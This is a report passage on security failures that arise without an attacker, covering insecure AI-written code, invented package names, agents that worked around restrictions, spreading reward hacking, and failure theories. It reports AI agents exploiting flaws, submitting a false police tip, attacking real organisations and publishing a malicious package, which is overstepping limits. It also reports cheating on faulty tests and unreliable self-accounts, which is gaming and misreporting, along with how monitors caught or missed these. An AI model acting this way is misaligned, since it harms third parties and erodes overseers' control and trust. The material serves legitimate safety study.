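A model that runs exactly as its developers tested it can still cause a security failure when people act on its output. Programmers run code that models write and install packages that models name. They also use models as agents that can browse websites, run commands and fill in forms without a person approving each step. In the failures described here, the people giving the instructions meant no harm.

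### Working code that is not secure

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns a report from the `reports` directory, and gets this:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("reports/" + name).read()
```

The function works for `june.txt`. It also works for `../passwords.txt`, because `..` means the directory above, so anyone who can choose the file name can read files outside `reports`. The developer wanted users to read only reports but didn't state that limit in the request, so tests based on the request would pass. A safe version would work out the full path first and refuse any file outside `reports`.

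Researchers therefore score function and security separately. *MACGen* (2026), which proposes a team of agents for writing secure code, also reports a joint score, the probability that at least one of k attempts both works and has no detected vulnerability. The joint score is needed because the separate scores don't determine it. If 90% of programs work and 90% are secure, anywhere from 80% to 90% could be both.

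*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code, running Sonnet-5.5, on 48 tasks with five separate sessions per task. One prompt asked the agent to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified, and the other asked for functional and secure code without naming any particular weakness.

| Prompt | Works | Secure | Both | Both in at least one of five sessions |
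|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| Function and security | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% | 91.7% |

With the first prompt, six tasks produced insecure results in all five sessions. These account for 30 of the 31 insecure results, so a developer who reruns the agent after an insecure result will probably get the same weakness.

The paper concludes that a general request for security makes code more secure but less likely to work, since the joint score rose by only about one point. But its percentages also show that working but insecure code fell from 18 of the 240 sessions to 2. Such code is the most dangerous kind, because developers usually notice when a program doesn't work. The request therefore seems worth making, though 48 tasks are a small sample.

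The tests may also account for some of the lost functionality. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 written security requirements for tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark of web server programs. In one set of runs, the model failed six tasks that it had passed without the requirements. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task required. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another rejected a request because it contained an unknown field. The password rule is arguably an improvement, but rejecting unknown fields is harder to judge because it would break any user software that sends them.

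Telling the model which weaknesses to avoid may help more. In the same study, 61% of programs were both correct and secure with no reminder, compared with 82% with a reminder tailored to each task. But writing such a reminder requires knowing the likely weaknesses in advance. The sample was also small, so the study had only about a one in seven chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points.

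Results are much worse on harder tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) contains 450 tasks in seven programming languages, ranging from filling in one function to rebuilding a whole source tree. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure. Six leading agents wrote code that mostly worked, but the best wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25% of the tasks. This figure doesn't estimate the rate for everyday programming, because the tasks are based on 150 real vulnerabilities, where code had already gone wrong. The results show that agents repeat many such mistakes, and that working code is poor evidence of secure code.

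### Packages that do not exist

Models also choose dependencies, and they sometimes name packages that no registry contains. In a 2025 USENIX Security study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

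In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was at 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level. Only 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained an invented name, partly because many answers named no package.

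Small open models still invent packages far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that all of them invented some packages. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 49% of the Ruby packages it named, and a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion invented 36% of its Python ones. Larger models in the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower.

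Invented package names are hard to count, partly because a package can have a different name from the module it supplies. Python code that imports `yaml` is correct, for example, although the package is called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some of these correct imports as invented packages and relied on outdated package lists. Checking every name against the live registries and removing other false matches lowered each model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

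An invented package name does little damage by itself. The package manager can't find the package, so the installation fails and the developer looks for the right one. But anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI or npm under an unclaimed name, and neither registry reviews a first upload. If somebody registers the name with malicious code, the same installation command succeeds and runs that code.

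When a model invents a package name, it makes an innocent error that leaves a vulnerability, as Avižienis and colleagues define the term. Registering that name later is a separate, deliberate act by someone else. The model's error is still a non-adversarial failure even if an attacker exploits it, much as Howard's leftover password would be if an intruder later read it.

So far, few people seem to register these names. Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, Churilov found 25 (about 1%) registered roughly six months later. He did not inspect most of these packages' contents. At least one had carried malware, another was empty, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the 25 registrations were not necessarily all attacks.

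His list of names that all five models invented was also public by mistake from April to November 2026, which let him test whether publishing such names leads people to register them. One of the 104 names now on the list was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to over 10%.

If the invented package names that somebody registered within six months appeared in models' answers as often as other invented names, they would make up about one in 2,000 package mentions. But an attacker would probably register the names that models invent most often, and one registration could reach users of all five models.

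Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a name the model invented, but only until an attacker registers that name. Comparing the name with a list of approved packages doesn't have this weakness. Developers can also look at a package's age and history, but age alone doesn't show that a package is safe. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

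### Agents that get round restrictions

An agent can cause harm directly because it acts before anyone reads its output. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and reached data that should have required an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

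On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

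The tip caused a loss of integrity by putting a false record into a system that investigators rely on. The damage was small, but mostly because the tip was marked as spam.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The police tip doesn't fit that description very well, because the published accounts mention no obstacle that Claude worked around, and an example task on a page with a form might naturally involve submitting the form. The tip looks more like the function that read any file, since the agent did roughly what the task asked but ignored a limit that a person would have assumed.

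Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs it had reviewed, so nobody outside it can calculate how often such incidents happen.

More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to break into a simulated system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in one such evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to an August report by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic has identified four incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports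 that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

In another evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute had enabled internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the task was to attack something and the testers had disabled the safeguards that ship with generally released models.

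### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's misconduct can affect the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure this effect. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, although the instructions forbade this. This matters for security because a project that releases whatever passes its tests would release the wrong code.

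When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow, as 33% of team agents did in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, where agents read that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

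Agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them, nearly always labelled as rejected, also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission and that they learn a method from the record. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted", which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats. If both are right, a team should remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of only labelling them.

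Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of copying than the label experiments, because Vaid did not control which agents cheated, apart from the planted one. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would produce clusters of cheats without copying. However, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, which copying would explain.

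Cheating did not spread on a second problem in the same networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When honest agents gave warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning helped much less once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% still cheated.

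Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so working in teams doesn't always lead to cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain starts in practice.

### Whether such an agent is an attacker

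None of these agents had a malicious user, but some acted as an attacker would, for example by exploiting a flaw to enter a system without permission. Engineers designing defences need to decide whether to treat an agent as a faulty component or as an adversary.

The best evidence for treating a model as a component comes from the four Claude incidents. In a longer assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the agents' actions resemble bad decisions more than malice.

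Some agents also behave better when their instructions are clearer, which is what we would expect if the fault lay in the specification. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, after a prompt that did not list which systems were in scope. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Vaid's agents cheated far less when one sentence was left out of the team instructions. Treating these failures as specification faults also keeps responsibility with the people who wrote the instructions and left the network open.

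The case for treating it as an adversary rests on how the agent behaves when something blocks it. A broken disk does not look for another way in. Lin and colleagues' point about intelligent opponents applies here too, because an agent that tries one method after another can defeat defences designed for chance without wanting to hurt anyone. (The next section considers the more general argument that optimisation itself acts like an adversary.)

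In the strongest example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted such statements and called this and other incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers replayed the run with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

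The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This makes the model's account of itself unreliable, a problem engineers normally have with attackers rather than components, but it doesn't establish a wish to deceive.

Agentic misalignment, Anthropic's term for a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, would support the adversary view more clearly. Anthropic has examined such behaviour in case studies but found no sign of it in the four incidents.

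These incidents count as non-adversarial failures under this report's definition, because no person in the process intended harm. That settles how to classify them but not how to defend against the next one. The two views lead to different precautions:

| | Faulty component | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Allow what the task normally needs, and state the limits clearly | Allow only what people could tolerate the agent misusing, and enforce the limits outside the agent |
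| Logging | Record enough to reconstruct a mistake, including the agent's reasoning | Record actions where the agent can't alter them, and don't rely on its reasoning |
| Testing | Measure error rates on typical tasks | Search for conditions that produce the worst behaviour |

For permissions, the difference affects how quickly a control has to work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This would limit a fault that does damage slowly, but it would not have stopped the police tip, because submitting a form takes seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, the company says its new tools blocked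 every case in the October report. It has still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools work reliably. This is safer, but it means the company can't grade Claude on real websites, so any remaining problems there may first appear with customers.

The incidents support the logging entry in the adversary column. The monitors Anthropic tested that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught such behaviour reliably. The company's first search for incidents also overlooked a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. A record of network connections, kept outside the agent, would probably have revealed them sooner. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it, and in the police case nearly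 twelve weeks passed before the police heard anything.

Testing on typical tasks would not have revealed much of this. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. In a simulation with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems. Vaid's results suggest another condition to test, since a developer who ran GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have measured a 7% cheating rate and missed the 94% rate.

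If people treated every agent as an adversary, they would have to review all its code and approve all its actions, which would remove much of the reason for using one. Whether to treat an agent this way can depend on what it can access. An agent that edits a copy of a program, has no network access and has its finished work reviewed can reasonably be treated as a component with a known error rate. An agent that holds passwords or can send forms to strangers needs limits that work even if it looks for a way around them.

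## General explanations and how well they fit the cases

Several general theories are meant to explain failures as different as a compiler removing code that wipes a password and an agent filing a false police tip. Most come from the study of industrial accidents or deliberate attacks. A theory that can be made to fit any case after the fact explains very little, so it helps to test each one on a case it fits badly as well as on cases it fits well.

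### Complexity and tight coupling

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified hazardous systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if people can follow how one fault leads to the next, and complex if separate faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Coupling is tight if trouble spreads before anyone can step in, and loose if there is some slack. Perrow argued that systems with complex interactions and tight coupling will have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Safeguards can add new kinds of accident, as at Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

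The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 fits the theory very well. Several ordinary conditions had to coincide before the defective update could do harm, and then each failing server passed its load to the next. The fault that made Claude drop its most likely token fits the first half of the theory. A workaround for one defect had hidden another, and engineers exposed the second when they tried to repair the first.

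Howard's password wipe fits this explanation badly, because it involved one function and one well-understood optimisation, and nothing cascaded. Debian's weak keys also fit badly, because they were the linear result of a two-line patch.

Perrow (2011) applied the theory to software in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*. He blamed integrated designs, whose parts depend on one another in many places, for both complexity and tight coupling. Modular designs connect their parts only through narrow interfaces, so errors tend to stay where they started. He relied on studies by MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one component affects others. They found that changes spread less in open-source programs, probably because scattered developers each work on their own part. A redesign of Mozilla made it more modular than a Linux system, which shows that a single team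 can achieve the same result on purpose.

Package ecosystems are a hard test for this argument. The left-pad package was about as modular as code can be, but its removal stopped thousands of projects from building because each new installation had to fetch it from the same registry. MacCormack's measure would not detect this tight coupling in delivery, since it concerns changes to a design, not the removal of a part.

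Perrow also explained that the dominance of Windows had not already led to disaster because users had millions of different combinations of security software, networks and servers, which limited how far any one problem could spread. That variety did not contain the failure caused by CrowdStrike's file, because the affected machines all ran the same security sensor. Perrow thought a software failure that killed 1,000 people or more might be only "five or ten years perhaps" away, but fifteen years later, none of the failures described here comes close to that.

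The theory can also be applied too broadly. In a later edition of the book, Perrow called the Y2K problem the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'". But its cause, storing years as two digits, was simple, and programmers understood it well in advance and had years to look for it. Counting it as a normal accident makes it hard to exclude any widespread software fault.

An older explanation is that complexity alone causes these failures. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep a system as small and simple as possible, because simpler designs are easier to test and validate, according to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarises a related principle, least common mechanism, as minimising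 the subsystems that many users share.

Both principles fit the package ecosystems. A typical npm application has more transitive dependencies than its developers are likely to read, and the few hundred packages that much of PyPI depends on are the kind of shared mechanism Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

But small programs and models fail too. Howard's function was short, and the mail filter with two weights was about as simple as a learned model can be. Some of the failures even came from making a program smaller, as Debian's patch did and dead store elimination does. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) describes the same problem in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other. It cites a description of optimisation as "replacing something that works with something that almost works, but is cheaper", and attributes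 many of the protocols' errors to designers who often left names out of the encrypted parts to save computation.

Economy of mechanism is still good advice if it means that people should be able to understand the whole design. Counting lines is a poor way to judge that, because the security of OpenSSL's random number generator depended on the line that Debian removed from RAND_add.

### Constraints on the whole system

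Looking for the defective part may be a mistake. Neumann (2004), in *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures*, points out that properties such as security tend to be emergent at the highest level, meaning they belong to the whole system and make no sense for a component alone.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a method on this idea. In her model, STAMP, losses happen when nothing enforces a constraint the system needs. Controllers, either people or programs, act on a process and receive feedback from it. Each controller relies on a model of that process, and if the model is wrong, the controller can do harm even though nothing has broken. In a typical case, friendly fire, a crew mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and follows its procedures correctly.

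The associated method of analysis, STPA, works from the loss backwards. Applied to the CrowdStrike outage, it would go roughly like this:

1. State the loss to prevent. Customers' computers stop working.
2. Find the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to that loss. The sensor in the Windows kernel receives a file that it cannot process safely.
3. Draw the control structure. CrowdStrike's release process sends files to the sensors, and the validator tells it whether a file is fit to send.
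4. List the unsafe actions. A controller can take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or too late. Here it could send a bad file, but it could also withhold a good one and leave machines open to a new attack.
5. Ask why the controller would do any of this. The validator relied on a definitions file that did not match the sensor.

The missing constraint is that the company may not release a file until the real sensor has processed it. CrowdStrike adopted such a test after the outage. The method also reveals the drawbacks of withholding files, which searching for the faulty line of code would not.

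*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which takes its title from a study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, describes how an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. This may explain why CrowdStrike sent out pattern files without a staged rollout. It can't explain the mismatched field, because people can't get used to a defect they don't know about.

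Young and Leveson extended STPA to security with few changes. The analyst considers deliberate actions only in the last step, when asking why a controller might do the wrong thing. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The controller registered a speed lower than the true one and sent a command to speed up. That command would have done the same damage if a failed sensor had caused it. They therefore advise engineers to control vulnerabilities before considering who might exploit them, which agrees with the impact-based definition of a security failure. They also reported that, in comparisons on safety problems, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, with less effort, but trials on security problems had barely begun.

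*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends STPA for the complex accidents that Perrow described and traditional risk management for linear ones. The CrowdStrike outage needed only one mismatch and one file, which suggests that STPA is useful for simple failures too.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Leveson's approach to AI and criticises many AI safety efforts for confusing safety with better functionality. Some of Kadadekar's quantised models illustrate the difference, because they kept their quality scores but lost many of their refusals.

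For learned models, the remedy is harder to apply than the diagnosis. An analyst can easily write that a guard model must not pass malicious prompts, but enforcing this requires something that can recognise them, which is what the guard model was meant to do. A limit outside the model, such as one on what an agent can access, is easier to enforce because it does not depend on recognising a category as vague as malicious prompts.

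Hindsight is also a problem, as it was with the test that would have caught Debian's fault. STPA works best for people who can draw the control structure in advance, which a developer with several hundred transitive dependencies usually can't do. Neumann, paraphrasing a definition by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, writes that in a distributed system you have to trust components that you may not know exist, which describes this developer's position well.

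### Behaviour that nobody promised

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, including behaviours the documentation does not guarantee. It predicts that an update can break programs without violating any documented guarantee, and that this happens more often as the number of users grows.

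Jsoup's change to how it escaped special characters is a textbook example, since the method kept its name and signature but tests failed in programs that used it. Another is the Linux kernel's first protected memory wipe, which worked partly because the function was in a separate file, though no compiler had promised to treat that as a barrier to optimization.

The law's condition that there be enough users also matters. Most of the average Maven library's public methods have no outside callers, so most changes affect few users. But Cloudflare's outage shows that one user can be enough. The query that generated its feature file relied on the database showing only some of its tables, and the program that ran the query was Cloudflare's own.

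The law applies to Howard's wipe only if "observable" means more than it does in the C standard. Besides leftover data, D'Silva and colleagues list other properties that a language standard often omits, including a program's memory use, stack layout, running time and power consumption. A compiler need not preserve a defence that depends on any of these, but attackers can observe them all, and programmers who write such defences depend on them.

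CrowdStrike's outage doesn't fit Hyrum's law, because the number of fields was written down and the sensor's code failed to match it. Debian's case doesn't fit either, since RAND_add is meant to mix in seed data. In both cases, the code failed to do what it was supposed to do. Hyrum's law also doesn't settle whether developers or users should change their code when users have come to depend on accidental behavior. The GCC developers who closed david_albert's report could accept the law and still reply that he should have put his null check first.

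### Free choice among acceptable results

None of these authors makes the comparison, but an optimiser, a dependency resolver and a training run have something in common. Each receives a description of acceptable results, finds one that meets it, and chooses among the candidates for reasons that have nothing to do with security:

| Process | What is acceptable | What decides among acceptable results | What users may lose |
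|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Any program with behaviour that the source allows | Speed or size | A wipe that limits how long a password stays in memory |
| Dependency resolver | Any set of versions within the constraints | Usually which version is newest | The behaviour that developers tested |
| Training run | Any model with a low average loss | Starting values and the order of examples | Reliance on the feature that makes an answer right |

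Call the set of acceptable results A and the set of results that users can live with U. Users are safe whatever the process chooses only if

A ⊆ U

If some results are in A but not in U, safety depends on which result the process happens to produce. Refinement makes this dependence precise for compilers, and in learned models this dependence is called underspecification.

This explanation predicts that checking more thoroughly against the same description will not help. A proof that GCC is correct would not restore the password wipe, and more mail with the same pattern would not distinguish the good filter from the bad one. The explanation also predicts that adding the missing requirement to the description should help if the process can act on it. The memset_explicit function does this for wipes, and a lockfile does it for versions. For learned models, the nearest equivalent is to train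 several copies and keep one that passes the stress tests.

The comparison is weakest for training. A language standard is explicit, so in principle anyone can work out whether a compiled program is acceptable, and one counterexample proves that it is not. A training objective is statistical. A model can reach a low average loss and still give some wrong answers, so no single mistake shows that it falls outside A. Developers also haven't agreed how low the loss must be. Dependency resolvers fall between the two because their constraints are exact but represent promises of compatibility that maintainers often break.

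Training can also go wrong when the objective leaves no free choice between results. The objective for the classifier that relied on surgical ink favoured the bad result rather than merely permitting it. Miscompilation doesn't fit either, because the compiler produces a program outside A. For example, reading the C standard more carefully would not have protected anyone from LLVM issue 114181.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

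The explanations so far treat failures as accidents, which are not aimed at a system's weakest point. Anderson and Needham contrast two imaginary machines: Murphy's computer, which goes wrong at random, and Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". A network controlled by an attacker behaves like Satan's computer. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adopted the distinction and described reliable programming as coping with Murphy's computer.

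A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 shows how different the two machines are. Alice wants to share a secret key with Bob. She signs the key together with the current time, encrypts the signed message so that only Bob can read it, and sends it to him. On a network that only loses or garbles messages, little can go wrong. But the signed part doesn't name Bob, so he can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed part again for Charlie, and send it on. Charlie then has a key with Alice's genuine signature and believes that he is talking to Alice. This flaw went unnoticed for twelve years, and a similar one in a protocol that Needham had helped to design went unnoticed for seventeen.

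The fix is to put the names in the message. Anderson and Needham propose a general rule, the explicitness principle, that designers should state names, times, assumptions and goals outright. This is close to the lesson of the previous comparison, because if a signed message doesn't name its recipient, someone else can choose one.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about designing secure systems, has a numerical example that explains why a low accident rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. Suppose a program takes an input of one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. The number of possible inputs is

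2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸

Suppose also that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A random input is one of these with probability 10⁻²³⁰⁸. At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10²²⁹⁹ seconds on average, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program may find a bad input in an afternoon. An accident rate measures how often ordinary use hits a bad input, whereas an attacker cares only whether one exists and how hard it is to find. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in zkVMs, where known compiler defects did no visible harm to existing programs but an AI agent could trigger some of them on purpose.

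A failure that needs no attacker can still be common. Howard's wipe failed on every run. A fault that affects one request in a billion will occur about ten times a day on a service that handles ten billion requests a day. Attackers often just exploit blunders in design or management. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which this caused most real security failures. One prepayment electricity meter protected the amount of money on a token but not the tariff, so a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent kept the meter running almost forever.

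Perrow cites an estimate that 70% of cybersecurity incidents are inadvertent. That is a reason to take accidents seriously, but the figure doesn't measure damage. Perrow himself says that an adversary can choose the target, whereas accidents strike at random.

The distinction between random failures and attacks is less clear for learned models. Ford and colleagues' formula often gives a fair estimate of the distance from an input to the nearest error, based on the error rate in random noise. Measuring random failures can therefore reveal something about a model's vulnerability to attack. But the noise has to cover every direction, and the variation among ordinary photographs does not.

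### Searching without an opponent

Agents that look for a way round a restriction are also hard to classify, because nobody in the process means harm but the agent's actions are far from random. Yudkowsky argues that security is difficult because "systematic, nonrandom forces" select for unusual outcomes. In his view, any strong optimisation process can be such a force, so an adversary is not essential.

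Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, makes the argument with two small calculations. If you draw one number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that it is above 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) If you draw a million numbers and keep the largest, about 32 of the million should be above 4, and the chance that none is is less than one in a trillion. Choosing the largest number therefore makes a very unlikely value almost certain, even without an adversary.

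The second calculation concerns small errors in a goal. A search draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. That number is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, and replacing 0.499 with 0.501 makes hardly any difference. If the search draws a million numbers, some will be extremely close to each end, and the one it keeps will almost certainly be next to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. With 0.501, it will almost certainly be next to 0. A slight mistake in the target therefore matters little in a weak search but can reverse the result of a strong one. Garrabrant concludes that people who build strong optimisers need a mathematician's precision even to get an approximately right answer. He does not ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he considers impossible.

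The deleted wipe fits this account surprisingly well. Programmers wipe a secret after they have finished using it, so nothing nearly always reads the wiped memory afterwards. An optimiser that looks for dead stores will therefore keep finding wipes, even though it is not designed to target secrets. Kernel developers repaired one wipe three times. D'Silva and colleagues observe that programmers who defend their code against optimisations are in effect treating the compiler as an adversary. They consider this undesirable because it complicates software and forces programmers to learn the compiler's internals.

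Many other cases involve no search. Nothing selected for the source map in the Claude Code package or for the duplicate rows in Cloudflare's feature file. Batching changes a few of a language model's answers, but the changes depend on how many requests arrive together, which doesn't favour harmful answers. So it seems wrong to treat every fault as if it were under selection pressure, which exists where something selects results by a criterion that happens to favour the failure.

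Yudkowsky draws a practical lesson from this by distinguishing ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from security mindset, which means removing the assumptions that an attack would exploit. To protect a file of passwords, an ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. This assumes that nobody who can read the first hidden place can read the next, but one flaw in the file system may expose them all. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, which lets the computer check a password but not recover it, so an attacker gains much less from reading the file. Some assumptions remain. The dialogue mentions that somebody might read the password from memory after the user has typed it, which Howard's wipe was meant to prevent.

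Another example in the dialogue closely resembles the case of the invented package names. Companies sent automatic email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which included bank account statements. A programmer can avoid this by foreseeing that someone might register the domain, or by sending mail only from domains the company owns, which works even without that foresight. For the same reason, a list of approved packages is safer than a check that a package exists.

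### Whether the analogy suits machine learning

Yudkowsky wants AI developers to think this way too. If a system could do damage by improving itself overnight, he would have it suspend itself after a set amount of progress and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than estimate how fast it is likely to improve. Safety then doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. The false police tip, which happened too fast for anyone to intervene, supports this advice on a small scale.

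Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the analogy with computer security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). His best argument is that gradient descent, unlike an attacker, will not change how it works to defeat a training method that gives a model good values 99 times in 100. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that get through. *How to Think About Security Failures* describes such a switch. One-time passwords stop people from stealing passwords, so attackers take over a user's computer instead and use the connection after the user has logged in.

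Pope adds that a chatbot's hostile inputs come from its users, and that the model does not steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its own rules. He also thinks perfect resistance to hostile inputs is too high a standard, because torture or exhaustion could make any person behave badly. He would instead judge people and models by whether they try to avoid such situations. Finally, he says security researchers learn quickly from breaking things because a successful break-in is usually obvious, whereas people working on AI values often can't agree on whether something is broken.

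Pope concedes that a model with bad values would itself be an adversary, and he and Yudkowsky both aim to avoid creating one. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which argues for the analogy, also describes the task as designing a smarter-than-human AI that does not become adversarial. The disagreement is about how hard that is. A roughly right method is enough if most reasonable choices of data and objective produce a well-behaved model, but developers need something like Garrabrant's precision if only a few do.

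A natural reply to Pope is that gradient descent can be dangerous without adapting. Training searches for models that score well, and a model can do so by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The flaw doesn't change, so more training gives the search more chances to find it. Pope answers part of this by arguing that training a model on an objective rarely makes the model want that objective, just as a model trained to predict text doesn't seek out text that is easy to predict.

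Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment partly supports both sides. Misconduct spread from the coding tasks to others, as someone with Yudkowsky's concerns might have feared, though the model had help finding the exploits. But changing the instructions prevented much of that spread, which suggests that the effect depends on what the model learns from the examples and not only on the score.

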